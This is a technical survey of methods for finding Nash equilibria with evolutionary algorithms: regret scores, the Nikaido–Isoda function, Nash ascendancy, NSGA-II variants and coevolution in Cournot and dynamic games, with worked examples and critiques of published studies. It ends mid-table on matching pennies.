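Pavlidis and colleagues' searches stalled when they wrote the rescaled numbers back into the population, probably because different raw numbers can represent the same mixture. One member may hold (0.2, 0.2) for a player and another (0.9, 0.9). Both rescale to (0.5, 0.5), so they score alike, but a mutation can still use the gap of 0.7 between them. Writing (0.5, 0.5) back into both removes that gap, and differential evolution gets its step lengths only from differences between members.

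McKelvey and McLennan give another approach, which lets the numbers roam and adds penalties to the score:

w(p) = v(p) + Σ (negative entries)² + Σᵢ (1 − player i's total)².

This is also zero exactly at the equilibria, but the penalties can be small compared with the payoffs. The vector of six zeros is not a valid profile, yet it scores only 3 in the three-player game. Every payoff computed from it is zero, and each player's probabilities sum to 0 instead of 1, which adds a penalty of 1 per player. The valid profile s11, s21, s32 scores 169. A search that minimizes w may therefore spend much of its time on invalid vectors unless the user increases the penalty weight.

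Gradient methods usually use a softmax, which raises e to the power of each raw number and divides by the player's total, so the results are valid probabilities. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one this way. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a search can approach a pure equilibrium but never reach it. If a player has two strategies whose raw numbers differ by 10, the weaker one still gets a probability of about 0.00005.

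### Continuous strategies and the Nikaido–Isoda function

A firm choosing a quantity or a price has infinitely many pure strategies, so step 1 would never end. The usual replacement is the Nikaido–Isoda function, which Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced in 1955. In the form that equilibrium searches minimise, it is the sum of the players' regrets:

N(s) = Σᵢ [max over y of uᵢ(y, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)].

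Like v, it is never negative and is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, provided that each maximum exists.

Suppose two firms with no costs choose outputs x₁ and x₂, and the market price is 12 − x₁ − x₂. If both produce 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. A firm that switched to 4.5 while the other stayed at 3 would earn 20.25, so each regret is 2.25 and N = 4.5. If both produce 4, each earns 16, less than at (3, 3), but neither can gain by changing its output alone, so this is an equilibrium and N = 0.

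The *relaxation method* is enough for payoffs as smooth as these. It computes every player's best reply, moves the profile part of the way towards those replies, and repeats. Starting from (3, 3) and moving halfway each time takes both strategies to 3.75, then 3.94, and so on towards 4. If the payoffs have kinks or jumps, calculus may not give the best replies, but a genetic algorithm can search for them.

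Evolutionary algorithms can also minimise N itself. Jauernig, Kołodziej and Stysło did this in *HGSNash Evolutionary Strategy as an Effective Method of Detecting the Nash Equilibria*, using a hierarchy of populations in which each individual is a whole strategy profile. For each profile, a subordinate routine finds every player's best reply with Powell's method, which needs no derivatives. The main routine then evolves the profiles to minimise the resulting sum.

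The hierarchy has three levels. On the first, a population of 20 searches coarsely, with strong mutation. Every ten generations, its best member can start a new population of ten that searches the surrounding region more finely. Second-level populations can start third-level ones in the same way. The binary version encodes a strategy in 6 bits on the first level and 18 on the third. For a strategy between −1 and 2.5, this reduces the grid step from about 0.06 to about 0.00001. A second version stores strategies as real numbers and halves the size of mutations from each level to the next.

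Jauernig and colleagues ran each version 30 times on two games, both with two players. In the first game, player 1 wants s₁ = s₂ − 1 and player 2 wants s₂ = s₁², which gives two equilibria, at s₁ = −0.618 and s₁ = 1.618. The real-number version reached an equilibrium in all 30 runs and took about a second per run. The binary version reached one in 20 runs and took about eight seconds per run. In the second game, each player controls nine variables, and the real-number version succeeded in 25 runs and the binary version in 17.

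The second game is easy to solve, even with 18 variables. Each player's loss is a sum of separate squares, so neither player's choice affects what is best for the other, and N reduces to a sum of 18 squares with a single minimum that any standard optimiser finds in moments. The better version still failed 5 times in 30, which is a poor result. The experiments also don't show how the hierarchy would perform with three or more players.

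In finite games, v can be computed exactly by checking every pure strategy. Searches on N rely on a numerical search for each best reply, which may stop at a peak that is not the highest. The regret then comes out too small, and a profile that is not an equilibrium can score zero. Recomputing the best replies at the final answer from several starting points can help catch this error.

N also has kinks where a player's best reply switches from one strategy to another. These kinks complicate gradient methods, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) cites the maximisation inside such scores as the obstacle to applying gradient descent to them directly. Evolutionary algorithms need only the value of N, so the kinks are not a problem for them.

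### Local minima above zero

A search that only accepts small changes that lower v can get stuck at a profile where v is above zero but every small change raises it. This can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium with these payoffs too.

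At mutual cooperation each player could gain 1 by defecting, so v = 2. If player 1 defects with probability 0.1, player 1's gain falls to 0.9, but player 2's rises to 1.2 because defecting pays more against a defector, and v rises to 2.25. If both defect with probability 0.1, v is 2.33. Mutual cooperation is therefore a local minimum, and a method that takes only small downhill steps will stay there. The plain sum of regrets also has a local minimum there. When both players defect equally often, neither score falls below 2 until they defect more than half the time.

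A run stuck at a local minimum is easy to detect. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the lowest value of v is always zero, whereas in ordinary minimisation it is usually hard to tell whether a lower value exists. A run that ends clearly above zero has failed, which is why McKelvey and McLennan recommend checking the final value.

A population helps because the search can continue from a member on the far side of the ridge, but the whole population may still converge on the wrong basin. The standard remedy is to restart from new random points. Gambit includes a tool that minimises v by gradient steps from as many random starting points as the user requests, and it can print the points where it gets stuck. According to Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*, the tool is not guaranteed to find any equilibrium.

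*An Adaptive Collaborative Neurodynamic Approach to Compute Nash Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* (Chen, 2025) combines the two ideas, using a gradient method to descend on v and a particle swarm to choose its restart points. Chen proved that the combination converges to an exact equilibrium with probability one. The theorem does not bound the running time, so it does not conflict with the hardness results. McKelvey and McLennan had already pointed out that every isolated equilibrium has a region around it from which steady descent on v leads to that equilibrium. Random starts will eventually land in one of those regions, but in a large game this may take a long time.

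Wang and colleagues proved a rate of convergence for gradient descent on the sum of regrets. They assumed convex payoff functions, which rules out such traps, but expected payoffs involve products of probabilities and are usually not convex.

### One player's payoffs swamping the sum

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 100 does not change the equilibria, since it changes none of that player's preferences, but it multiplies that player's part of v by 10,000. Suppose the three-player game has two candidates, one in which only player 3 can gain, by 0.05, and another in which players 1 and 2 can each gain 1 and player 3 nothing. Their scores are 0.0025 and 2, so selection favors the first. With player 3's payoffs multiplied by 100, the scores are 25 and 2, and selection favors the second. The search then mostly reduces how much player 3 can gain, and turns to the other players only once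 player 3 has almost nothing left to gain.

The remedy is to divide each player's payoffs by the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoff before the search starts. For the three-player game the divisors are 9, 8 and 12. The gains at s11, s21, s32 become 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and player 3's share of the score falls from 85 percent to 73 percent. A single extreme payoff, such as a loss of a million, can make a player's range so large that dividing by it shrinks all that player's other gains to almost nothing. A smaller divisor chosen by hand works better in that case.

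Since version 16.2.0, Gambit has normalised v so that multiplying all payoffs in the game by a common factor does not change it. Without this, switching from dollars to cents would multiply v by 10,000 and make any fixed threshold meaningless. The players' payoffs still need to be put on the same scale as each other.

### Noisy payoffs

Payoffs often come from a simulation, or from sampling the players' actions instead of summing over the whole payoff table. Each estimated gain has a random error, and step 2 turns these errors into an upward bias. Suppose a true gain is 0 and its estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1. Negative estimates become 0 and positive ones stay, so the squared gain averages 0.005 instead of 0. With 50 such terms, an exact equilibrium scores about 0.25, the same as the half-and-half profile in the three-player game without noise.

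The bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so reducing it from 0.25 to 10⁻⁸ would take 25 million times as many.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) lists v and the Nikaido–Isoda function among the scores with this defect, and introduces a score that doesn't take a maximum. If every player uses every pure strategy at an equilibrium, all of a player's pure strategies must have the same payoff. The paper therefore scores a profile by adding up the squared differences between each strategy's payoff and the average payoff of that player's strategies.

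Multiplying two independent estimates avoids the bias that squaring one noisy estimate would bring back. For example, an estimate that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has a mean of 0, but its square is always 1. The product of two independent draws averages 0, the correct value. Finding equilibria that leave some strategies unused also requires a small bonus for randomising, which keeps every probability above zero and makes the answer approximate.

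*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) reports that the estimates are unbiased but have high variance, and it credits Meng and colleagues with a lower-variance alternative, the Nash Advantage Loss.

Unbiased scores work well for gradient methods because the errors largely cancel over many small steps. They help evolutionary selection less, because it favours members whose scores are too low by chance. In differential evolution, such a member can survive for the rest of the run because better candidates with accurate scores cannot replace it. The practical defence is to rescore surviving members in every generation, average the results, and evaluate the final answer on fresh samples that were not used to choose it.

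## Comparing two strategy profiles directly

Selection only requires deciding which of two candidates to keep, and an algorithm can do that without scoring either of them. Rodica Lung and D. Dumitrescu proposed a rule for this in 2008, which they named *Nash ascendancy*. Lung (2016), in *Direct Evolutionary Search for Nash Equilibria Detection*, describes the aim as solving a game directly instead of first turning it into an optimisation problem.

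### Counting the players who would switch

Suppose everybody is playing profile P, and Q is some other profile. For each player, check whether that player would gain by moving alone to their own strategy in Q while the others stay at P. The number of players who would gain is k(P,Q):

k(P,Q) = the number of players i for whom uᵢ(Qᵢ, P₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(P).

The count k(Q,P) is defined the same way, starting from Q. P beats Q if k(P,Q) is smaller than k(Q,P), and the two profiles tie if the counts are equal.

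In the three-player game with nine equilibria, let P be s11, s21, s31 and let Q be s12, s22, s32. P is an equilibrium, so k(P,Q) = 0. At Q all three players get 0, but they would get 3, 4 and 2 if each switched alone to their strategy in P, so k(Q,P) = 3. Since k(P,Q) is smaller, P beats Q.

The same comparison works for mixed profiles, but it can rank them differently than regret does. The two parents in the earlier example of the evolutionary loop were (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), with largest regrets of 2.18 and 2.50. At both profiles, all three players would do better with more weight on their first strategy. Players 2 and 3 would therefore gain by switching from their strategies in the first parent to those in the second, while only player 1 would gain by switching the other way. The second parent wins because fewer players would gain by leaving it, even though its largest regret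 is higher.

A comparison needs one deviation payoff per player in each direction, so six for three players, plus the payoffs at the two profiles. It doesn't require finding any player's best reply, which helps when strategies are continuous or very numerous. The computational advantage shrinks if the algorithm compares every member of the population with every other. With 100 members and three players, that takes 29,700 deviation payoffs, about as many as computing v for all 100 members if each player had 100 pure strategies.

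### Why the unbeaten profiles are the equilibria

A profile, pure or mixed, is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no other profile, pure or mixed, beats it. The proof has two short parts.

1. *Nothing beats an equilibrium.* If E is an equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, so k(E,Q) = 0 for every Q. To beat E, Q would need k(Q,E) below zero, and a count cannot be negative.
2. *Something beats every other profile.* If P is not an equilibrium, some player i gains by switching alone to some strategy. Let Q be P with only that one change. Then k(P,Q) = 1. From Q, only player i has anything to switch, and switching back loses what they gained, so k(Q,P) = 0. Q beats P.

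It follows that two equilibria always tie, at 0 to 0.

Dumitrescu, Lung and Mihoc (2009), in *Evolutionary Equilibria Detection in Non-cooperative Games*, call a rule for comparing profiles a *generative relation* for a kind of equilibrium if its undominated profiles are exactly the equilibria of that kind. Pareto domination is generative for Pareto equilibria by definition, and Gaskó, Lung and Dumitrescu (2014), in *Computing Strong Nash Equilibria for Multiplayer Games*, adapted the two-part proof to strong equilibria. The idea also appears outside this group, in *On incremental deployability* (2018), which characterises Nash equilibria as the states that no other state "evolutionarily dominates".

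Being generative is a fairly weak property, and the relation "lower v wins" has it too. The property guarantees that a search can settle permanently only at an equilibrium, but not that the search will get near one.

### Going round in circles

Scores put all candidates in order, so if A scores lower than B and B scores lower than C, then A scores lower than C. Nash ascendancy lacks this property, as matching pennies shows. Player 1 wants the coins to match, and HT denotes the profile where player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails.

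- HT beats HH, because player 2 gains by switching from heads to tails.
- TT beats HT, because player 1 gains by switching to tails.
- TH beats TT, because player 2 gains by switching to heads.
- HH beats TH, because player 1 gains by switching to heads.

Each comparison ends 0 to 1, and the fourth leads back to the starting profile. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, study such structures in their own right. They draw an arrow between any two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, pointing to the one that player prefers. For matching pennies, the graph is a single loop of four arrows.

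Mixed profiles mostly don't offer a way out of the circle here. They fall into four groups by which way each player leans, leaving out those where a player mixes exactly evenly. Every profile where both players lean towards heads beats every profile where player 1 leans towards tails and player 2 towards heads, however strong or slight the leanings are. The same holds for the other three steps of the circle. Within the group where both lean towards heads, a profile wins if player 1 is closer to always heads and player 2 is closer to always tails. If only one of those is true, the two profiles tie. Distance from the equilibrium plays no part in the comparison, so (0.55, 0.55) only ties with (0.95, 0.95).

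Selection by this rule therefore pushes a population around the equilibrium of matching pennies rather than towards it. The equilibrium beats every profile in which neither player mixes evenly, by 0 to 1, so a search that lands exactly on it will keep it, but the rule does not favor profiles for being close to it.

Lung acknowledges that the relation is not an order and relies on experiments to show that it can guide a search. Similar cycles are a familiar problem when populations evolve against each other, and *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists countermeasures, including an archive of earlier solutions that keeps the search from losing them.

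A closely related rule, *pairwise dominance*, has been proven to work in particular two-player zero-sum games. P dominates Q if k(P,Q) = 0, meaning that no player at P can gain by switching to their strategy in Q. Per Kristian Lehre showed in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2022) that a population-based algorithm using this rule for selection approximates the equilibrium of the game BILINEAR in expected polynomial time. *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) covers a simpler search that keeps a single pair of strategies and replaces it only when a new pair dominates it. These results concern pure equilibria. In matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, pairwise dominance goes through the same cycle.

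### Ignoring the size of gains

Nash ascendancy counts the players who would gain but ignores how much they would gain. In matching pennies, if the profile (0.55, 0.55) is compared with (0.95, 0.51), player 1 would gain 0.08 by moving from 0.55 to 0.95 and player 2 would gain 0.008 by moving from 0.55 to 0.51, so the count for the first profile is 2. The count for the second is 0 because neither player gains by moving to 0.55, so the second profile is preferred. But its largest regret is about 0.92, since player 2 could do far better by always showing tails, while the largest regret at the first profile is 0.11. A search could therefore replace a fairly good approximation with a very bad one.

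Ignoring the size of the gains is also an advantage in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a search on v can get stuck at mutual cooperation. Under Nash ascendancy, a small step towards defection wins by 0 to 1 if one player takes it and by 0 to 2 if both do, so the search does not get stuck there. The same holds for any game in which every player has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. In the three-player game, moving the child (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.95, 0.9, 0.9) brought it closer to an equilibrium but worsened its largest regret. Nash ascendancy accepts that mutation by 0 to 1.

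Dumitrescu and colleagues tried to put the size back in. Their 2010 paper adds up the changes in payoff instead of counting the gainers:

m(P,Q) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(Qᵢ, P₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(P)],

and P beats Q if m(P,Q) is smaller than m(Q,P). They tested both rules on three firms choosing how much to produce, with 100 profiles, 30 generations and 30 runs. At the equilibrium each firm earns 14.06. With Nash ascendancy the final populations averaged 14.05 or 14.06, but still contained profiles in which a firm earned about 12.4 or 15.1. With the summed rule every profile paid 14.06. Dumitrescu and colleagues caution that this game is a particular one, and that in others the payoff differences would need normalising before anybody adds them up.

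Normalising would not be enough, because the summed rule is not generative for Nash equilibria. In the three-player game, take the two equilibria s11, s21, s31 and s12, s21, s32. If players 1 and 3 each switch alone from the first towards the second, their losses total 21. If they each switch alone in the other direction, their losses total 7. The rule therefore prefers the first, with −21 against −7, although both are equilibria. It favours the equilibrium whose players would lose more by switching, so a search that uses it will tend to discard the others. In matching pennies it has the opposite weakness, because the equilibrium ties with every other profile.

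### "Gain" or "gain or stay equal"

Several papers print the definition of k with ≥ instead of the > used above, which also counts players who would be exactly as well off. Dumitrescu and colleagues do this, as do Sărăşan, Mihoc and colleagues (2010) in *Global Search and Local Ascent for Large Cournot Games*. Lung's 2016 paper gives both versions and uses the strict one (>) in the proof.

The looser count breaks the first half of the proof for mixed equilibria. A player who mixes at an equilibrium would do equally well with any other mixture of the same strategies, and the looser count includes every such player as willing to leave. An example in matching pennies is the comparison between the true equilibrium and the profile where both players show heads 90 percent of the time.

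| Starting profile | Player 1's payoff: stay, switch | Player 2's payoff: stay, switch | Count with > | Count with ≥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both at 0.9 | 0.64, 0 | −0.64, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lower count wins. Under the strict count, the equilibrium beats the other profile 0 to 1. Under the looser count, it loses 2 to 1, and it would lose by the same margin to every profile in which neither player mixes evenly. Pure equilibria with ties can also lose under the looser count. In the ten-player game that pays only if everybody chooses *in*, everybody choosing *out* is an equilibrium, but it loses 10 to 0 to everybody choosing *in*.

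The looser formula may only be a misprint. Lung (2010), in *About Selecting the "Best" Nash Equilibrium*, prints ≥ but then compares the only equilibrium of a two-player game, which is mixed, with 100 random populations of 100,000 profiles each. The equilibrium beat every profile. Under ≥ it would have lost to practically all of them, so the program must have used the strict count. In the production games that Sărăşan and colleagues and Dumitrescu and colleagues ran, both versions give the same result for the equilibrium, because each firm has a single best quantity and no ties arise.

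An implementation of the rule for mixed strategies should use the strict count with a small tolerance. Computers store probabilities such as 1/3 only approximately, so payoffs that should be equal can differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and a bare > would count that difference as a gain.

Lung's 2010 paper also uses the rule to choose between equilibria. Equilibria all tie with each other, but they may beat different shares of a large random sample of profiles, and Lung suggests picking the one that beats the most. This probably doesn't measure anything a player would care about. In the three-player game, the equilibrium with payoffs of 9, 8 and 12 beats about 90 percent of profiles drawn uniformly at random. The one with payoffs of 9, 8 and 2 beats about 96 percent, so Lung's method would pick it, although player 3 gets a sixth as much and the other players get the same.

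### Unbeaten in a population

The proof compares a profile with every other profile of the game, including any that differs from it by a single profitable switch. A population of 50 or 100 may not contain such a profile, so a profile can be unbeaten in the population without being an equilibrium. In a population made up of HH and TT, for example, player 2 would gain by switching from either profile and player 1 would not. The two profiles therefore tie at 1 to 1, and both are unbeaten though neither is an equilibrium.

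In the extreme case, all members of the population are identical. No player has a different strategy to switch to, so every comparison ends 0 to 0 and every member is unbeaten, wherever the population has converged. Unlike v, Nash ascendancy does not show when a run is stuck, so it is necessary to compute the regrets of the profiles the run returns.

Without a score, it is also hard to know when to stop and which candidate to report. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, call choosing a stopping time a major open problem for algorithms that evolve competing populations. They point out that without a single fitness value, identifying the best strategies so far is subjective and takes a lot of computation.

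### Direct Evolutionary Search

Lung's 2016 algorithm, Direct Evolutionary Search, is about the simplest one that can be built on the rule. It has no recombination.

1. Draw a random population. Each member holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pure strategy of every player. Compute each member's payoffs.
2. For every member, pick another at random. If the other one beats it, copy the winner into a separate population of children.
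3. With probability pₘ, change a child's numbers by +ε or −ε, where ε is here a step size and not a regret. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
4. Let children replace parents. Lung does not spell out the condition, but presumably a child has to beat the parent whose place it takes.
5. Stop after a fixed number of generations, or earlier if no child has replaced a parent for 100 generations. Return the members that no other member beats.

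If step 4 works that way, the algorithm can never lose an exact equilibrium, because no child beats one, but it can lose a good approximation, as the comparison of (0.55, 0.55) with (0.95, 0.51) showed.

For seven small games, Lung used 50 members, pₘ = 0.5 and a step size of ε = 0.5. If every change is exactly 0.5, as the description has it, a number that has reached 0 or 1 can afterwards only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Two equal numbers become an even mixture when they are rescaled to add up to 1, so mutation alone produces the equilibrium of matching pennies quite often. This probably explains how Lung's runs could reach that equilibrium exactly, with an average distance of 0, although the comparison does not steer towards it. An equilibrium whose probabilities are less easily reached in steps of 0.5 is a harder test.

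### Swapping the rule inside NSGA-II

The other common approach is to change how an existing multi-objective algorithm compares candidates. The usual choice is NSGA-II, from *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). It normally looks for Pareto-efficient solutions, and each generation goes as follows.

1. Create as many children as there are parents, and pool the two groups.
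2. Put every candidate that no other candidate in the pool dominates into the first front. Set these aside, find the undominated ones among the rest for the second front, and continue until everyone has a rank.
3. Fill the next generation front by front. If the last front does not fit, keep the candidates in its least crowded parts.

To find Nash equilibria, the algorithm uses the players' payoffs as objectives and replaces Pareto domination in step 2 with "P beats Q". The rest stays the same. *Analysis of Cognitive Radio Scenes Based on Non-cooperative Game Theoretical Modelling* (Cremene and Dumitrescu, 2012) applies this version to two radios that each choose how many of 24 channels to occupy, at a cost of 3 per channel. A population of 100 converged to the equilibrium of 7 channels each in fewer than 20 generations. *Emergence of Techno-Social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments* (2012)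 reports similar results using the same rule in a form of differential evolution.

These games have no cycles at the equilibrium, but Nash ascendancy can still produce cycles among other profiles. Pareto domination never produces cycles, so any finite pool has at least one undominated candidate, and NSGA-II's sorting depends on this. Under Nash ascendancy, a pool may have no undominated candidate. For example, a random population for matching pennies will almost certainly contain all four combinations of the two players' leanings toward heads or tails. Every member then loses to some other member, so the first front is empty and the sorting cannot start. An implementation needs a fallback for this case, but Dumitrescu and colleagues do not describe one in their account of the adapted NSGA-II.

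Sărăşan and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each candidate a fitness equal to the number of others that beat it, so candidates that beat one another in a cycle share the same fitness. Their algorithm also occasionally refines its best profile by raising or lowering one firm's output by a fixed amount and keeping the change if the new profile beats the old one. When only one player's strategy differs, the new profile wins exactly when that player gains. The refinement therefore lets firms improve their own profits one at a time. This works in a market like theirs but would cycle forever in matching pennies.

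## Giving each player a separate population

Sărăşan and colleagues' refinement, in which one firm at a time adjusts its output for its own profit, can also serve as an algorithm on its own. In this approach, called *coevolution*, each player has a separate population of strategies, whose members survive based only on that player's payoff. Unlike the methods described so far, coevolution never evolves a complete profile.

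### The coevolutionary loop

1. Draw a random population of strategies for every player.
2. Pick opponents for each population, either the best current member of every other population or a random sample of members.
3. Score each strategy by the payoff its player earns against those opponents.
4. Select, recombine and mutate within each population.
5. Pass the results to the other players, either as soon as one population has finished or after all of them have, and return to step 2.

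The number of payoff calculations depends on how opponents are chosen. With four players and 50 members in each player's population, scoring every member against the current best members of the other populations takes 200 payoff calculations per generation. Scoring against ten sampled groups of opponents takes 2,000. Playing out every combination of members would take 6.25 million games.

If the populations stop changing, and each has searched its own strategies thoroughly, their best members form a Nash equilibrium. But the populations may never stop changing. Scores don't help much in judging progress because they are relative. A strategy's score can fall because its opponents improved, or rise because they got worse.

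Separate populations can cycle, but they can also disengage, which Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, describe as one population becoming so strong that the other barely learns. If every member of the weaker population loses to the current opponent, they all score the same and selection cannot favor any of them.

Mourad Sefrioui and Jacques Périaux introduced a well-known version in 2000, the *Nash genetic algorithm*. In the two-player form, player 1's population searches over x while y stays fixed at the best value that player 2 found in the previous generation. At the same time, player 2's population searches over y with x fixed at player 1's previous best. The two populations then exchange their new best values.

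### Updating all at once or one at a time

Whether the players update together or in turn can decide whether the search converges. Suppose n firms sell the same product, and price minus unit cost is 202 minus total output. A firm's best reply is then

(202 − the others' output) / 2,

and in equilibrium each firm produces 202/(n + 1), or 40.4 with four firms. The table starts all four at 50 and has them play exact best replies.

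| Round | All at once (every firm) | One at a time (firms 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| 1 | 26 | 26, 38, 44, 47 |
| 2 | 62 | 36.5, 37.3, 40.6, 43.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 40.2, 38.7, 39.7, 41.7 |
| 4 | 89 | 40.9, 39.8, 39.7, 40.7 |

If every firm produces d more than its equilibrium output, each one faces (n − 1)d extra output from the others and responds by producing (n − 1)d/2 less than its equilibrium output. Each round therefore multiplies the deviation by −(n − 1)/2. With two firms, the deviation halves each round and the search converges. With three, it keeps its size, so outputs that start at 50 alternate between 50 and 51. With four or more, it grows. In round 5 of the example, the formula gives −32.5, so all four firms produce nothing. Each then responds with 101, and the market alternates between 0 and 101 forever.

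Updating one firm at a time works because this market has a hidden common objective:

F = 202 Σᵢ qᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σ_{i<j} qᵢqⱼ,

where qᵢ is firm i's output. The slope of F with respect to qᵢ equals the slope of firm i's profit, so a firm that raises its own profit also raises F. F has a single peak, at the equilibrium, and the firms climb it one coordinate at a time. When they all move together, each corrects the whole error alone and the corrections add up.

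Most games have no such function, and in matching pennies taking turns only repeats the four-step cycle of the previous section. Taking turns can also fail in Cournot markets, where firms compete by choosing quantities. *Determination of sequential best replies in n-player games by Genetic Algorithms* describes a method in which a genetic algorithm finds one firm's best reply at a time and an outer loop improves the precision. The method converged in four of five Cournot models and failed in the fifth, where sequential best replies diverge. One of the four contained "local traps", profiles where no firm would gain from a small change in quantity but at least one would gain from a larger change. Classical local search stops at such profiles, but a population spread over a firm's whole range of quantities can find the larger change.

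Simultaneous updates can also converge if each player moves only part of the way to its best reply, as in the relaxation method. If every firm covers a fraction w of that distance, each round multiplies their common deviation from equilibrium by 1 − w(n + 1)/2, so the search converges when w is below 4/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for four firms and 0.19 for twenty. One generation of a genetic algorithm usually covers only part of the distance, so a Nash genetic algorithm may converge in a market where exact best replies diverge. If each population runs to convergence before the exchange, its updates are close to exact best replies and the search can diverge.

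### Learning from one's own population or from everyone's

Economists have used coevolving populations to model how firms learn. In *individual learning*, a firm breeds new strategies only from its own population, while in *social learning* it also draws on strategies its competitors have tried. Mattheos Protopapas, Francesco Battaglia and Elias Kosmatopoulos compared the two in *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, using three markets, with 4 and 20 firms, and running each setting 300 times. Their social versions pool all the firms' strategies, breed a new generation from the pool and divide it among the firms.

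With individual learning, the market's total output came close to the equilibrium, but the individual firms' outputs did not. In one of the four-firm markets, every firm produces 86.94 in equilibrium. In a typical run, the firms' average outputs were 93.8, 98.4, 89.4 and 64.6, with a mean of 86.5. The firms never played the equilibrium in any simulation of individual learning. With social learning, the same four averages were all between 86.99 and 87.01.

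A likely reason is that profits are much more sensitive to an error in total output than to an unequal split of it. In this market, if all four firms produce one unit too much, each firm's incentive to cut back is seven times as strong as that of a firm producing one unit too much while another produces one too little. Selection therefore corrects the total quickly, but populations that have lost their variety can stay stuck with an unequal split.

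Social learning can also lead firms away from equilibrium, as the linear market in the same study can illustrate. Price is 256 minus total output, unit cost is 56, and in equilibrium each of the four firms produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm raises its output to 50, its profit drops to 1,500, but the others' profits drop to 1,200. A learner who compares firms within that one game will copy the output of 50. Repeated copying drives the firms towards the competitive outcome, in which each produces 50 and none makes a profit. Jasmina Arifovic's 1994 algorithms, which updated the populations after every game, converged to the competitive outcome. In the 2009 study, each firm tried many strategies in different games before any breeding took place. By then, most strategies of 40 had earned 1,600 in games without the deviator, more than the 1,500 earned by producing 50.

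The social versions succeeded only with suitable settings. In one market with 20 firms and a mutation rate of 0.0001 per bit, the populations reached a state in which every strategy was the equilibrium quantity, and they spent 26 percent of the generations there. At a rate of 0.001, they never reached it. In the settings the study presents in detail, the average time to reach this state ranged from about 2,000 to 3,750 generations.

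Two features of the experiments made the task easier. First, the firms were identical, so a quantity that suited one suited all of them. Pooling would make no sense if their costs differed, a limit that Protopapas and his co-authors acknowledge. Second, they set the largest allowed output to exactly three times the equilibrium quantity, which guarantees that the equilibrium lies on the grid of quantities the algorithm can represent but requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

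### Rezaee's method for dynamic games

In a dynamic game, the players act repeatedly and their actions change a shared state, such as the water level of a reservoir. Alireza Rezaee's *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (January 2026) applies coevolution to such games. A candidate lists every player's action at every stage, so three players and three stages give nine numbers. For each player in turn, the algorithm fixes the other players' strategies at the best found so far and applies selection, crossover and mutation only to that player's numbers. It scores the results by that player's total cost, then updates that player's best strategy. A second method replaces the genetic algorithm with a particle swarm and improves each particle with a local search.

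Rezaee's account of the genetic algorithm leaves the update order unclear. In one description, each player uses the others' best strategies "from the previous iteration", so all players update at once. In the other, each player uses the others' current best strategies and broadcasts its own new one immediately, so players update in turn. With four firms and exact best replies, the Cournot example above diverges if the firms update at once and converges if they update in turn.

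Rezaee claims flexibility in the number of players and stages, but tests only one three-player game and one two-player game. In the three-player game, both methods came close to the solution from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last stage. The swarm took about 1,300 iterations, averaged over ten runs, and its answers varied by less than 0.01. In the two-player game, the genetic algorithm needed 10,000 generations to satisfy the equilibrium conditions to within about 0.05 when the players followed feedback rules. These small games give little evidence of how the methods would perform with ten players.

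Rezaee also reports that the dynamic programming solution sometimes fails the Nash test, because a player can lower their cost by deviating, while the evolutionary solutions satisfy it more robustly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the solutions closely match. The explanation may be that the strategies are of different kinds. Dynamic programming finds rules, such as "pump this much if the water stands at this level", while the nine numbers are fixed actions. If one player pumps more today, an opponent who follows a rule pumps a different amount tomorrow, but an opponent with fixed actions does not react. A deviation that would not lower a player's cost against the rule can therefore lower it against the fixed actions. The two kinds of equilibrium generally differ, so a fair test would have to compare strategies of the same kind.

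Rezaee credits the smooth improvement of the scores to *elitism*, which copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. Elitism guarantees that the best score never gets worse in ordinary optimisation, but not in a game, where a preserved strategy's score can worsen when the other players change their strategies. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium.

### Why selection circles a mixed equilibrium

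The Cournot equilibrium is *strict*, meaning each player's strategy is their only best reply. At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between several strategies, so selection does not keep the populations at that mixture.

In matching pennies, each player can have a separate population made up of heads-players and tails-players. Each type reproduces in proportion to its average payoff plus 2, where the added 2 keeps the rates positive. Suppose 60 percent of player 1's population and 50 percent of player 2's play heads.

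| Generation | Player 1: heads | Player 2: heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.112 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 40.1% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 36.5% | 0.138 |
| 4 | 45.9% | 35.3% | 0.153 |
| 5 | 38.7% | 37.2% | 0.171 |

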